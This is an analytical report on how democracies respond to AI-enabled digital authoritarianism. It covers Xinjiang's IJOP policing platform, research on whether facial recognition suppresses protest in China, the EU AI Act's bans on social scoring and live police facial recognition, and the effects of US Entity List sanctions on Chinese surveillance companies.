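# How Democracies Respond to AI-Enabled Digital Authoritarianism: Bans, Blacklists and Alliances

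## What digital authoritarianism is and how a response to it can be judged

Digital authoritarianism is a government's use of digital technology to monitor, censor or control people without accountability. Its tools include camera networks, internet filters, phone tracking and databases that combine records from many parts of the state. Artificial intelligence (AI) now sorts much of the information these tools handle. China has built the most extensive system of this kind. Democracies have responded by banning some uses at home, restricting trade with the companies that supply the equipment, and proposing alliances. How much these responses can achieve depends partly on what the technology does for the governments that use it, and researchers disagree about that.

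### A practice, whatever the type of government

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) reviews the older usage of "digital authoritarianism", which meant authoritarian governments using information technology to surveil, repress and manipulate populations at home and abroad. By that definition, a democracy could not engage in it. Many researchers now apply the term to practices rather than regimes, because similar systems exist in countries with very different constitutions.

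Sania and colleagues compared six systems: licence-plate readers made by the American company Flock Safety, British police vans with facial recognition, an Amsterdam model for detecting welfare fraud called SlimmeCheck, the Israeli military's targeting system Lavender, the Moscow metro's face-payment system Sfera, and the main policing platform in China's Xinjiang region. In democracies and autocracies alike, they found that data collected for one purpose was used for another, and that users could ignore safeguards. Sfera was offered to Muscovites as a convenient way to pay fares, but by 2022 the authorities had used it to detain 141 residents for taking part in protests. American officers who search Flock's records must log a reason, but it is often too vague to audit.

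The comparison is one-sided because Sania and colleagues looked for features that enable abuse and left those that might restrain it for later work. Their results therefore show that democracies can engage in these practices, not that they do so to the same degree. One of their six cases, SlimmeCheck, hints at a difference in degree. Tests showed that it wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often than others, and the city scrapped it after a series of bias audits. It is the only one of the six that officials have formally dismantled.

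### How facial recognition works, and what AI adds

Facial recognition starts with enrolment, in which software converts a photograph of a known person, such as one from an identity card, into a list of numbers called a template. Templates are designed to be similar for two pictures of the same face. When a camera picks up an unknown face, the software converts it in the same way and computes a similarity score against each stored template. The operator sets a threshold, and any score above it counts as a match. Lowering the threshold helps the police find more of the people they are looking for, but also leads them to stop more people by mistake.

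A small error rate can still produce many false alarms when the crowd and the list are large. Suppose the police compare 50,000 passers-by with a list of 1,000 wanted people, and the software wrongly matches only one pair in ten million. That makes 50 million comparisons and about five false alarms. If ten people on the list walk past and the system detects nine, then five of its fourteen alarms are false. A list a hundred times longer would produce about 500 false alarms.

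Remote biometric identification means identifying people at a distance, without their participation, by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database. It differs from unlocking a phone with one's face, which involves a single comparison and the owner's willing participation. Identification can be live, as people pass a camera, or retrospective, using stored footage. Because retrospective identification happens later, it can identify someone who attended a demonstration but was not on any list that day.

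Older surveillance relied on large numbers of people. East Germany had one secret police officer for every 166 inhabitants, or one agent for every 6.5 if informers and part-time spies are included, according to Weber's *Data-Centric Authoritarianism*. Devices could record a conversation, but an officer still had to listen to the tape. Software now does much of this listening and watching, which reduces the cost and labour of surveillance. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), a study of Chinese police purchases, provides some direct evidence. It found that local police forces hired significantly fewer people a year after buying facial-recognition software, and that more of the recruits went to desk jobs. Beraja told Olvera (2024), in *How AI surveillance threatens democracy everywhere*, that such systems provide the deterrence of a patrol without the expense.

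AI is still only one part of digital authoritarianism. Many of the biometric databases, internet filters and payment records that it draws on are older than the recent advances in machine learning. The newest part is the general-purpose language model. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026) describes a suspected intelligence operation, aligned with the Chinese government, that misused Claude models from the American developer Anthropic until the company disrupted the operation.

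### Xinjiang: from sensor to police visit

Xinjiang, in China's far west, is home to the Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim Turkic peoples. Since late 2016 the authorities there have carried out mass detentions, and estimates that Human Rights Watch considers credible put the number of people held in "political education" camps at up to a million. Police use a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, or IJOP, to help choose whom to investigate. *China's Algorithms of Repression*, a 2019 Human Rights Watch report, examines the system most closely. The organisation obtained a copy of the app that officials use to communicate with the platform and had Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse engineer it.

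The platform receives data from cameras, some with facial recognition, from "wifi sniffers", which record the identifying addresses of nearby phones and computers, and from checkpoints on roads and at the gates of housing compounds. Officials add more by hand during home visits and street stops, including a person's blood type and the colour of their car. The system links all of this to the person's national identity card number.

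The platform then checks for departures from what its designers defined as normal, such as a driver buying petrol for a car registered to someone else, a household using more electricity than expected, or a person leaving their registered district without permission or staying abroad "too long". The app also lists 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp. When the platform flags something, it sends an "investigative mission" to an officer's phone. The officer questions the person or their relatives, may search their phone, and reports back on whether they seem suspicious. The system also generates lists of people for officials to consider for detention.

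Checkpoints receive warnings too. One man told Human Rights Watch (2019) that a week after his release from arbitrary detention, an orange alarm went off as he entered a shopping mall. The police who came for him advised him to avoid public places.

Much of the system's logic appears to be plain if-then rules, and Human Rights Watch suspected that the system was less sophisticated than officials advertised. It uses AI mainly in its inputs, in cameras that can recognise faces. It did not save much labour in Xinjiang, because the software generated work that people had to do. Kang (2025), in *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China’s surveillance state brick by brick*, an Associated Press investigation, reports that Xinjiang recruited nearly 100,000 officers to go door to door and wired more than 7,000 police outposts. The fall in police hiring that Beraja and colleagues measured applies to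 ordinary Chinese policing, not to Xinjiang.

Human Rights Watch never logged in to the app or connected to the central servers, so it could not establish what analysis runs there or whether the platform connects to police systems elsewhere in China. Kang learned more from leaked emails, a leaked copy of software from Landasoft, a Chinese company whose product powered the platform, and interviews with 16 former Xinjiang police officers, officials and engineers. Leaked documents show that the platform flagged 24,412 people as suspicious in a single week of 2017, and that most of them were detained. The platform made mistakes, although superiors told officers that computers cannot lie. Engineers rushed to fix a bug that had wrongly put hundreds of people in the high-risk category, and a former officer who checked identity cards found that cameras often misidentified people.

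*Hikvision's Links to Human Rights Abuses in East Turkistan* (Setiwaldi, 2023), a briefing for a Uyghur advocacy group, collects evidence from contracts. Hikvision, the world's largest maker of surveillance equipment, won a tender for about 35,000 cameras in one Xinjiang county, including 4,835 around the county's 967 mosques.

The United Nations human rights office, OHCHR (2022), was the most cautious of these investigators and reached a similar conclusion. It interviewed 40 people with first-hand knowledge and examined several sets of leaked police files. It judged some of the files highly likely to be authentic, could not verify others, and based no finding on leaked files alone. It still saw the key elements of a consistent pattern of invasive electronic surveillance directed at Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities. The Xinjiang government told the Associated Press that it uses surveillance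 to prevent terrorism and crime, respects privacy and targets no ethnic group. That defence is hard to reconcile with the app's categories, since most of the behaviour they cover has no clear connection to terrorism.

### Does it control dissent?

Xinjiang is an extreme case, so it offers little evidence of how well surveillance works on the rest of China's population. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, argue that the observed effect of surveillance falls well short of its promise. Months of protest against pandemic lockdowns in 2022 grew into open criticism of the national leadership, despite heavy censorship and widespread cameras. People stay angry about unpaid wages and seized land even when algorithms delete posts about them. Constant monitoring may even erode the public trust that keeps people from protesting.

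The essay's main statistical support is the *China Dissent Monitor*, in which Freedom House, an American non-governmental organisation, counts protests and other acts of dissent. Kevin Slaten, who leads the monitor's research, co-wrote the essay. The monitor logged more than 5,000 cases in 2025, and the total for the first eleven months was 48% higher than in the same period of 2024, according to Tibetan Review, citing an analysis for Sky News. For July to September 2026 the monitor recorded 948 cases, more than in the previous quarter but 33% fewer than a year earlier, according to 吳 (2026), in *中國「異見」遍地開花！美NGO統計*. Freedom House links the fall to tighter censorship and warns that it may not reflect what is actually happening.

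That explanation is plausible. When Freedom House checked 2,970 posts about protests on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, two-thirds had disappeared. But if censorship can cut the recorded number of protests by a third, the count is a poor guide to whether protests are rising or falling, which weakens the sceptics' best evidence. The count also cannot include protests that surveillance prevented.

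Beraja and colleagues found a way to get at those. Comparing places with more and less police AI would mislead, because local governments buy more of it after unrest. So they used the weather. Some conditions make protest more likely, particularly when there is unrest elsewhere in the country, and no police chief controls them. For each Chinese prefecture (the level of government below the province) and each quarter, they estimated, in simplified form:

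unrest = *a* × AI stock + *b* × protest weather + *c* × (protest weather × AI stock) + controls

The AI stock is the facial-recognition technology that the local police had bought up to the previous quarter. If the technology suppresses protest, *c* should be negative, because the same weather should bring out fewer people where the police own more of the technology. In the baseline estimate, *b* is about 0.92 and *c* about −0.23, with each variable measured in standard deviations. The effect of protest weather is therefore about a quarter smaller in a prefecture whose stock is one standard deviation above average. AI bought by other branches of government had no such effect, which makes it less likely that the result is only due to some prefectures being richer or more modern.

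A quarter is a real effect but far from total control. The baseline estimate of *c* is also statistically weak, significant only at the 10% level, though its significance improves with further controls. The unrest data come from the GDELT project, which draws on news reports, so a local government that buys more cameras and also hides more protests could produce part of the same pattern. The economists say that China's political stability does not so far rest mainly on AI.

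Some of the effect may be bluff. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, who has interviewed security personnel in many countries, told Olvera that agencies often exaggerate how powerful their systems are. People who believe they are being watched may stay at home even if the cameras can't recognise them. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship (2025)* supports this with a formal model in which more surveillance leads people to censor themselves even if punishments stay the same. It cites a real-world example from a democracy, the immediate drop in visits to privacy-sensitive Wikipedia articles when the American National Security Agency's online monitoring became public in June 2013.

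The two positions differ less than they seem to. Carrozza and colleagues accept that surveillance may be suppressing some dissent, and Beraja and colleagues estimate how much. The best reading of the evidence is that facial recognition reduces the frequency of protest in China by a modest and uncertain amount but does not remove the causes.

### Three responses and four tests

The European Union has banned some uses of AI, including social scoring (rating people over time by their behaviour or personal traits in ways that cause them unjustified or unrelated harm) and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places. The United States has put Chinese surveillance companies on its Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which suppliers may not send controlled US items without a licence. The third response, alliances of democracies, would coordinate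 such restrictions and offer other countries an alternative to Chinese equipment.

The American listings are a form of export control, a rule that certain goods, software or know-how may leave a country only with a government licence. Officials can grant the licence, attach conditions or refuse it. The rule can depend on what the exporter sells (an item-based control) or on who receives it (an end-user control). The distinction matters for surveillance, which runs largely on ordinary computers. After the Tiananmen massacre of 1989, the United States banned sales of military and policing gear to China, but sanctions experts told Kang that the ban takes no account of newer technologies or of general-use products that police can also use. An end-user control can stop the sale of an ordinary server to police, provided that officials know who the real buyer is.

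Such measures can succeed or fail in four separate ways, and each needs its own evidence.

The most demanding test is whether a measure reduces repression in the target state. Evidence of this would be fewer detentions or dismantled checkpoints rather than lost sales. The Xinjiang evidence gives reason to doubt that restricting chips would pass this test, because a platform that runs on if-then rules and a large police force does not need the newest ones. Beraja's condition, as Olvera reports it, is that a control must impose real losses on repressive leaders, which it cannot do if they trade little with the countries imposing it.

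A measure might instead weaken the suppliers, which would show in their revenue, products and access to parts. But domestic contracts, which no foreign government can cancel, help cushion them. Beraja and colleagues found that two years after a Chinese AI company won its first police contract in a place with recent unrest, it was producing about 49% more software than before, much of it for commercial customers.

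A response can also be judged by whether it limits the spread of digital authoritarianism to other countries. Carrozza and colleagues think the danger is greatest in states that lack China's dense network of informants and local officials but can now buy part of that capability ready-made. A measure passes this test if these governments end up with less surveillance rather than just a different vendor.

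The last test is whether a measure protects people at home, so a European ban could fully pass it without changing anything for Uyghurs. A measure passes if police and agencies stop doing what the law forbids. The vague entries in Flock's search logs are a reason not to treat a written safeguard as proof that they have stopped.

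## The European Union's bans on social scoring and live facial recognition

The European Union's AI Act is the most detailed attempt by democracies to restrict their own use of these tools. Article 5 bans practices that the Union considers incompatible with fundamental rights, and the original bans have applied since 2 February 2025. A company that breaks them risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides how far its own public authorities can be fined.

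The Article 5 bans on social scoring and on live facial recognition by police matter most for digital authoritarianism. The article also forbids building face databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet or camera footage, and using people's biometric data to infer traits such as their race, political opinions or sexual orientation. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* is the main guide to these bans and works through dozens of examples. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

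### Social scoring

The ban in Article 5(1)(c) applies only if a practice meets three conditions. Someone must sell, put into service or use an AI system. The system must evaluate or classify people over a period of time, based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics. The resulting score must lead to worse treatment that is either unrelated to the context the data came from, or unjustified or disproportionate to what the person did.

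The European Commission reads most of these terms broadly. A score can be a number, a ranking or a label. The worse treatment need not cause damage, so singling someone out for an extra fraud inspection is enough. The ban can still apply when an official makes the final decision, if the AI's output played a sufficiently important part in it. It covers companies as well as governments, and an organisation can break it by relying on a score that another organisation produced.

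The ban on social scoring most clearly covers blacklists of the kind often associated with China. The Commission describes a hypothetical municipality that lowers residents' trustworthiness scores for returning library books late, putting rubbish out on the wrong day or doing too little volunteering. Residents with low scores lose public benefits or come under closer surveillance. This system would be illegal because the penalties are grossly disproportionate to the behaviour.

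Actual Chinese practice is harder to classify. China's best-known blacklist bars people who have failed to obey court judgments from buying plane and high-speed rail tickets. If officials compile such a list by applying a fixed rule, they may not be using an AI system at all, because the Act's definition of AI excludes software that only executes rules written by people. Much of the rule-based policing platform in Xinjiang might fall outside the definition for the same reason. A European government could therefore build a harsh but technically simple system without breaking this ban. Opponents of the system would have to rely on data-protection, equality or constitutional law.

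Whether the ban covers a welfare-fraud score depends on the data used. An agency may use AI to look for fraud in household allowances if the data is relevant and the agency collected it lawfully. It may not add a claimant's social media behaviour, work performance or spouse's nationality, which have no apparent connection with entitlement to the benefit. Another Commission example, modelled on the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal, is a tax authority that sorts parents into fraud categories using criteria such as low income and dual nationality, then stops their payments and demands money back. That system falls under both parts of the third element. Amsterdam's SlimmeCheck would have been a closer call, because a biased error rate alone does not determine whether a system is banned. A court would also have to consider where the data came from and whether the extra scrutiny was justified.

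An ordinary credit score is lawful if it is based on income, spending, debts and other financial circumstances, and if the lender follows consumer-credit law, which forbids taking information from social networks. A credit agency that refused someone a housing loan because of unrelated personal characteristics would break the ban on social scoring.

These cases depend largely on whether data is "relevant", and legislators have a large say in that. The European Commission treats compliance with a law that specifies the relevant data as a strong sign that a scoring practice is legitimate. That law must respect EU law, so a government can't just declare library fines relevant to housing. But the test gives less protection where the state's purpose is broad. Police may score individuals using behaviour from many parts of their lives if the data is relevant to preventing or investigating crime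 and the consequences are proportionate. A separate ban stops them from basing a prediction that someone will offend solely on a profile or personality traits, but leaves them considerable room to use these alongside other information.

### Live facial recognition by police

Article 5(1)(h) bans only the use of live remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces for law enforcement. *Prohibited practices*, a summary by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, makes clear that selling the equipment is legal.

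In the definition, "remote" excludes checks on a traveller who steps up to a passport gate, because the traveller actively takes part. A publicly accessible space can be privately owned or require a ticket, so shops, stadiums and metro stations count, but prisons, border checkpoints and websites do not. "Law enforcement" includes private organisations acting on police instructions, but not those acting on their own behalf.

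"Live" is the most difficult term. The Act counts matching after a short delay as live, so that police cannot evade the ban by waiting a few minutes, but it doesn't define how long a short delay is. The European Commission suggests that matching stops being live, at the latest, once the person has probably left the place where the camera recorded them.

Police can still use live identification for three purposes, where it is strictly necessary:

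- to search for particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing persons;
- to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to people's lives or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack that is present or foreseeable;
- to locate or identify a suspect in one of 16 kinds of serious crime, such as murder, rape or drug trafficking, if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in that country.

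The Commission's examples show where the limits fall.

| Use of facial recognition | Does the ban apply? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Police scan a football crowd for anyone on a broad watchlist | Yes | Nothing links the people on the list to the match |
| Police scan streets for a burglar over one weekend | Yes | Burglary is not a listed crime |
| Police look for a wanted drug trafficker they expect at a festival | It may be exempt | The crime is listed and the search has a specific target |
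| Police look for a kidnapped child within a set area and time | It may be exempt | The search is for a victim of abduction |
| A shopping centre looks for shoplifters on its own behalf | No | This is not law enforcement |
| A shopping centre looks for shoplifters on behalf of the police | Yes | This is law enforcement, and shoplifting is not listed |
| Police identify a protester from stored footage | No | The matching is not live |

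The exceptions apply only in member states that have passed a law allowing live identification for some or all of the three purposes. That law may set stricter conditions than the Act. Where there is no such law, the ban is total, even during a terrorist attack. Governments must notify the Commission of these laws within 30 days of adopting them.

Before using a live facial recognition system, the police must assess its effects on fundamental rights and register it in a non-public section of an EU database. They then need permission for each use from a court or an independent administrative authority, which must be satisfied that the use is necessary and proportionate, and limited in time, area and the people sought. In an emergency, they can start first, but must register the system soon afterwards and request permission within 24 hours. If permission is refused, they must stop at once and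 delete the data and results. They may never make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based on a match alone.

These conditions are demanding, but even a "targeted" search for one person in a crowd requires the software to scan every face that passes. Police also do not always need to know which person they are looking for. The European Commission accepts that if they have information about an attack planned for a certain time and place, they may search for any member of the terrorist group responsible, using a database of its members.

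### What remains outside the bans

The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for national security, defence or military purposes. According to *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, a company that sells the same product to police and to an intelligence service must still comply. The exclusion could matter a great deal, because governments that want to watch their opponents often describe them as a security threat.

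The bans also do not cover sales abroad. The Act defines placing a product on the market as supplying it on the Union market, so a European company does not break Article 5 by selling a social-scoring system to a foreign government for use in that country. Any restriction on such sales has to come from export law.

Article 5(1)(h) does not cover private companies' use of live facial recognition, but data-protection law often prevents it. The Dutch data-protection authority would not let a supermarket scan its customers for shoplifters, and a French court rejected a test of facial recognition at the entrances of two schools because less intrusive methods, such as badges, were available.

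The largest omission from the bans is retrospective identification by police, which the AI Act classes as high-risk and therefore allows under certain conditions. Under Article 26(10), police searching for a particular suspect will need approval from a judicial or administrative authority within 48 hours, and may not run untargeted searches that have no link to a crime, a threat of one or a missing person. They will not need approval for the initial identification of a potential suspect from verifiable facts about the offence.

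Those conditions were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), came into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027, along with most other duties for high-risk systems of this type. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to bring older systems into line, unless the design changes significantly before then. The Omnibus left the ban on live identification in force but delayed one related safeguard, the rule that two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

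Until then, police who search stored footage must follow the EU's existing data-protection rules for law enforcement, which let them process biometric data only when strictly necessary. In *Glukhin v Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Moscow police had violated a peaceful protester's rights by using facial recognition to identify and find him. In an example based on that case, the European Commission describes police using stored footage and photographs from social media to identify the organiser of a protest held without notifying the authorities. The Commission concludes that Article 5 does not prohibit this, but adds in a footnote that its strict necessity is "questionable".

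### Hungary's law against Pride marches

In March 2025 Hungary's parliament passed a law that let police ban Pride marches on the grounds of protecting children, fine people for attending a banned march, and use facial recognition to identify them. The maximum fine was 200,000 forints, or about €500.

Article 5(1)(h) applied only if the matching was live, and in that case none of the three exceptions could justify it. Attending a march is not one of the listed crimes, and it carries a fine rather than a four-year prison sentence. Hungarian police send images to a state forensic institute, which compares them with official photographs. Civil-liberties groups argued that this could happen fast enough to count as live. Under the Commission's test, that would depend on whether marchers were still likely to be in the street when the result came back. A court would need evidence of how the police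 worked on the day, because the text of the Hungarian law could not settle the question.

The AI Act defines law enforcement mainly in terms of criminal offences, and Hungary treated attendance as a lesser infraction, so it could also argue that the ban did not cover its police. The argument is weak, because the definition also includes protecting public security, and EU courts do not simply accept a country's own classification of an offence.

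The Commission said it was examining the law, and its president, Ursula von der Leyen, called on the Hungarian authorities to let Budapest Pride go ahead. Police banned the march, but more than 100,000 people took part on 28 June 2025. The following month, police announced they would not take action against participants. Hungary's change of government in April 2026 did not settle how short a delay must be for facial recognition to count as live.

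The case is poor evidence that Article 5 restrains a determined government. The threat of identification existed for months before the march and could deter people even if no camera ever matched a face. People deciding whether to march could not know how quickly the police would run the search.

### Enforcement

The Future of Privacy Forum found that no authority had announced any action under Article 5 by early 2026, a year after the bans took effect. This is partly because national authorities only gained the power to enforce the bans in August 2025, although people could already go to court. Enforcement is also divided among many bodies. Ireland's draft law, for example, splits responsibility for the prohibited practices among its central bank, workplace-relations body, media regulator and data-protection commission.

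An absence of cases might mean that police and companies are obeying the law, or that nobody is checking. The Act's reporting system should provide better evidence on live identification, because police must notify national authorities of each use and the Commission must publish annual figures based on those notifications. But the reports depend on police recognising their own conduct as live identification, and in Hungary the dispute was over whether police conduct counted as that.

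### Should the ban be total?

The case for bans like these is that repression becomes much easier once the equipment, databases and trained staff exist. A government that has to pass a law, state its purposes and ask a judge each time cannot quietly start using a camera network to track its critics. Officials can also cite the rules to refuse an order, and citizens can enforce them in court.

Civil-liberties groups reply that the exceptions defeat the purpose of the ban, because a city that wants to find one kidnapped child must install cameras and software that can find anyone. In their view, the exceptions justify building the infrastructure, and a later government would only need to change the rules for using it. The European Commission confirms that installing such systems is legal and that only certain uses are forbidden. In one of its examples, police put cameras capable of live facial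 recognition near places of worship, doctors' offices and venues popular with LGBT+ people. The EU's data-protection authorities called in 2021 for a general ban on automatically recognising people in public spaces. The European Parliament voted in 2023 to prohibit live identification there without exception, but national governments insisted on keeping it for serious cases.

Supporters of police use answer that a total ban would also harm people. The Commission gives the example of an attack on a Christmas market that kills 12 people, where police use cameras at nearby railway stations to follow the escaping attacker. Officers watching dozens of screens might miss the attacker. Police can also point out that most of the cameras already exist, and that needing a judge's permission, keeping to a limited area and deleting unauthorised results are real restraints on how they use them.

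The police have the better argument about emergencies and civil-liberties groups the better one about infrastructure, but Hungary's case suggests that both may have concentrated on the wrong boundary. Even if live identification had been banned entirely, Article 5 would still have allowed Hungarian police to film the march and identify people the next day. Whether a match takes three seconds or three days makes little difference to someone afraid of being punished for protesting, though it matters far more to police trying to catch someone who is fleeing. A rule designed mainly to protect dissent would restrict the retrospective identification of peaceful protesters at least as tightly as live searches. The Union has instead postponed the limited conditions it had already agreed for retrospective use.

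## The US Entity List and the Chinese surveillance companies

Unlike the EU's bans, export law can restrict sales to the police in China, and the United States has used it most directly. On 9 October 2019, the Commerce Department added 28 Chinese organisations to its Entity List over the repression in Xinjiang. Twenty were police institutions: the regional public security bureau, 18 bureaus under it and a police college. The other eight were companies. Hikvision and Dahua make cameras; SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu develop facial recognition; iFlytek specialises in speech recognition; and Meiya Pico sells tools for extracting data from phones. The eighth company, Yixin, is much less well known.

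The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) listed both the police and the companies. It accuses the police of committing human rights abuses against Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities, and the companies of enabling those abuses.

### What a listing does

A listing brings a licence requirement for every item subject to US export rules, including ordinary commercial goods that normally need no licence. The requirement applies whether the listed body is the buyer, a middleman or the final user. For most items, the Bureau of Industry and Security starts from a "presumption of denial", so an applicant needs a strong reason to succeed. It decides case by case on a few kinds of equipment, such as gear that protects against chemical or biological agents.

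US export rules also cover American-made goods anywhere in the world and some foreign goods made with sensitive American technology, according to the law firm Covington's briefing *U.S. Department of Commerce Adds 28 Chinese Entities to the Entity List* (2019). The rules generally cover any other foreign product if more than 25% of its value is controlled American content, meaning parts that would need a licence if shipped separately to the same country.

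Suppose a Taiwanese factory makes a $100 circuit board with $40 of American parts. If $30 worth of those parts would need a licence for China, the factory needs a licence to sell the board to Hikvision. If only $10 worth would, the factory doesn't need a licence, even though an American company would need one to ship any of the parts directly to Hikvision.

A listing does not restrict what the company sells, freeze its assets or stop Americans from buying its shares. Other US measures do some of these things, and people often confuse them with the Entity List.

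| Measure | What it restricts | Who must obey it |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Supplying the company with items under US export rules | Exporters and resellers anywhere |
| Treasury investment list | Buying the company's shares and other securities | American investors |
| Procurement ban | Buying the company's surveillance products | US government agencies |
| Import ban | Bringing the company's equipment into the United States | Importers and sellers |

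The procurement ban is older than the 2019 listings. Donald Trump signed it in August 2018, and it covers Hikvision among others, according to the International Campaign for Tibet's *Developing technological totalitarianism in Tibet*. The import ban comes from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which stopped approving new Hikvision and Dahua surveillance equipment in November 2022 and extended the ban in June 2026. These measures may protect American networks and take customers away from the companies, but they don't stop camera factories in Hangzhou from getting parts.

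Kondi (2026), in *Hardwired Repression*, a report for the Washington research group C4ADS, found that the Xinjiang subsidiary of the state-owned operator China Telecom runs at least four data centres. The subsidiary also has contracts with the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps (XPCC), a paramilitary organisation that governs part of the region. Kondi points out that the parent company's place on a Treasury list has not prevented this, though there was little reason to expect it to, since that list restricts investment. The report recommends adding China Telecom and its provincial subsidiaries to the Entity List.

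### How American technology still gets through

In 2019, a listing did not extend to a company's subsidiaries, so an American supplier could sell to an unlisted subsidiary that was not acting as a front for its parent. The Commerce Department tried to close this gap in September 2025 with the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed ones. That November, the US government suspended the rule as part of a trade truce with China, and the suspension runs until 10 January 2027.

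Resellers are harder to deal with because the law already covers them, and the difficulty is enforcing it. A Chinese distributor that lawfully buys a hundred American servers and passes ten to a listed police bureau without a licence breaks US rules, but American officials have little chance of finding out. Almost four years after Hikvision was listed, The China Project's *Hikvision still sells Uyghur-tracking surveillance cameras, and they use NVIDIA chips* (2023) reported that the company's products still contained Nvidia processors. The chips' presence alone does not show when or how they reached Hikvision.

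Some buyers are not on the list. In government records, Kondi found an October 2024 contract in which a vocational school run by the XPCC agreed to buy a "smart campus" system for about $113,000. It called for 15 Hikvision facial-recognition devices, five for the canteen and ten for building entrances, each able to hold 50,000 faces. The system would send an alert with a photograph whenever a student broke curfew. The contract also specified desktop computers with Intel processors and Nvidia graphics cards. The US item-based controls on advanced AI chips did not cover the cards, which are too weak, and the end-user controls did not cover the school, which was not among the 28 bodies listed in 2019, although the XPCC's police were. The contract doesn't prove that the equipment was delivered, but it indicates that the school expected to be able to get it.

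The Associated Press investigation by Kang (2025) found that American companies had sold billions of dollars' worth of technology to Chinese police, government agencies and surveillance companies over about two decades. Landasoft, whose software powered the Xinjiang policing platform, had earlier been an agent for IBM's i2 policing software. In 2019 Dell promoted a laptop with "all-race recognition" that it had developed with Yitu. Thermo Fisher marketed DNA kits to Chinese police as suitable for Uyghurs and Tibetans until 2024. Most of the companies that responded said they had complied with the law. If they are right, the problem was more what the law allowed than smuggling. Much of this trade came before the listings, so it is better evidence of how China built the system than of how well the 2019 controls work.

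Rented computing power is a newer gap. A company that runs its software on chips in someone else's data centre never receives the chips, and for a long time the United States did not treat this as an export. A November 2026 rule addresses such rentals, but it is too recent for its effects to be known.

### What happened to the listed companies

Despite these gaps, listing seems to harm the average listed company. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, used accounts from 2012 to 2024 to compare 149 listed Chinese companies with similar unlisted ones. They measured how much each group changed after the listings. The difference is the effect of listing if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

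Revenue fell by 58% relative to the comparison group, employment by 33% and total assets by 36%. The drop in revenue grew from 35% after one year to 82% after five, though the five-year figure covers only companies listed before 2020. Albertson and colleagues found no significant change in solvency, so the companies seem to have shrunk without failing.

The solvency result is weak because the study includes only companies with at least three years of accounts after listing, which excludes any that soon collapsed. Of the 1,227 Chinese entities on the list, the economists could match 660 to any financial data and use only 149. They also could not see whether a listed company had moved business into a new, unlisted affiliate. If some did, part of the 58% reflects business that continued under another name. That possibility makes the suspended Affiliates Rule more important than the headline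 figure suggests.

It is also odd that restricting what a company can buy would cut its sales so sharply. Albertson and colleagues suggest that products get worse without American parts, that companies cannot fill their orders, or that customers see a listed supplier as risky. These explanations have different implications for surveillance, because a Chinese police bureau has much less reason than a foreign retailer to drop a risky supplier.

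Studies disagree about whether placement on the Entity List reduces or increases companies' innovation. Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), in *Technological Decoupling*, a World Bank paper, identified 182 companies on the list in patent records and compared listed companies with others that had similar patenting histories. Listing reduced patent applications by 9.9%, or by 14.0% after adjusting for quality, measured by citations from later patents. Zhang, Lee and Lou (2025), in *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*, found that listing significantly increased both patent applications and research spending among companies on mainland stock exchanges between 2017 and 2022.

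Both results could be right. Cao and colleagues found that the decline came entirely from companies that had worked with American inventors. Companies without such partners did not patent less, and by some measures they patented more. The companies with the largest stocks of patents also suffered less. A sample of big, established companies could therefore easily show a rise. Zhang and colleagues found the increase mainly among companies facing strong competition and high production costs, which may have had the most reason to develop substitutes.

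The effect of sanctions may also change over time. A Chinese study of publicly traded companies, *美国对华出口管制对中国企业技术创新投入的影响研究*, found that being added to the Entity List at first reduced spending on innovation, but that the effect faded and had turned positive by the fifth period after listing. Patent counts are weak evidence of whether a company has replaced the chip it lost. None of these studies measures repression, and a camera company could lose half its revenue abroad without any effect on policing in Kashgar.

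The three best-known companies fit the averages badly. Hikvision's revenue rose 60% before adjusting for inflation, from RMB 57.7 billion in 2019 to RMB 92.5 billion in 2025. The average company in the study by Albertson and colleagues had revenue of about RMB 700 million before it was listed, so Hikvision was about eighty times larger. Hikvision's revenue grew by about 27% a year in the five years to 2019, but only about 8% a year from then to 2025. The listing probably contributed to the slowdown, but the pandemic, China's property slump and the difficulty of growing quickly at that size must have contributed too.

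The Treasury put SenseTime on the investment list in December 2021, days before the company was due to sell shares in Hong Kong. SenseTime postponed the sale, then completed it the same month without American investors. Its revenue rose from RMB 3.0 billion in 2019 to 4.7 billion in 2021, but was back down to 3.8 billion in 2024, when it lost 4.3 billion. By then, most of its revenue came from generative AI. Megvii applied to sell shares in Hong Kong in August 2019, weeks before it was put on the Entity List, but never sold them. It then spent more than three years trying to join the Shanghai exchange before withdrawing in November 2024. American measures may have made it harder for both companies to raise money, but both were already losing a lot of money.

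Chinese police contracts bring these companies data as well as income. In *Data-Intensive Innovation and the State* (2023), Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman studied facial-recognition companies before and after they won police contracts, comparing contracts in places where the police had many cameras with those where they had few. Companies with access to more footage later produced substantially more commercial software. An algorithm trained on police video can also recognise customers in a shop, so work for the state helps a company compete elsewhere. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja and colleagues likewise found that companies' software output jumped after a first police contract. These findings suggest that a listed company may draw closer to the police as its foreign business shrinks, although nobody seems to have tested that.

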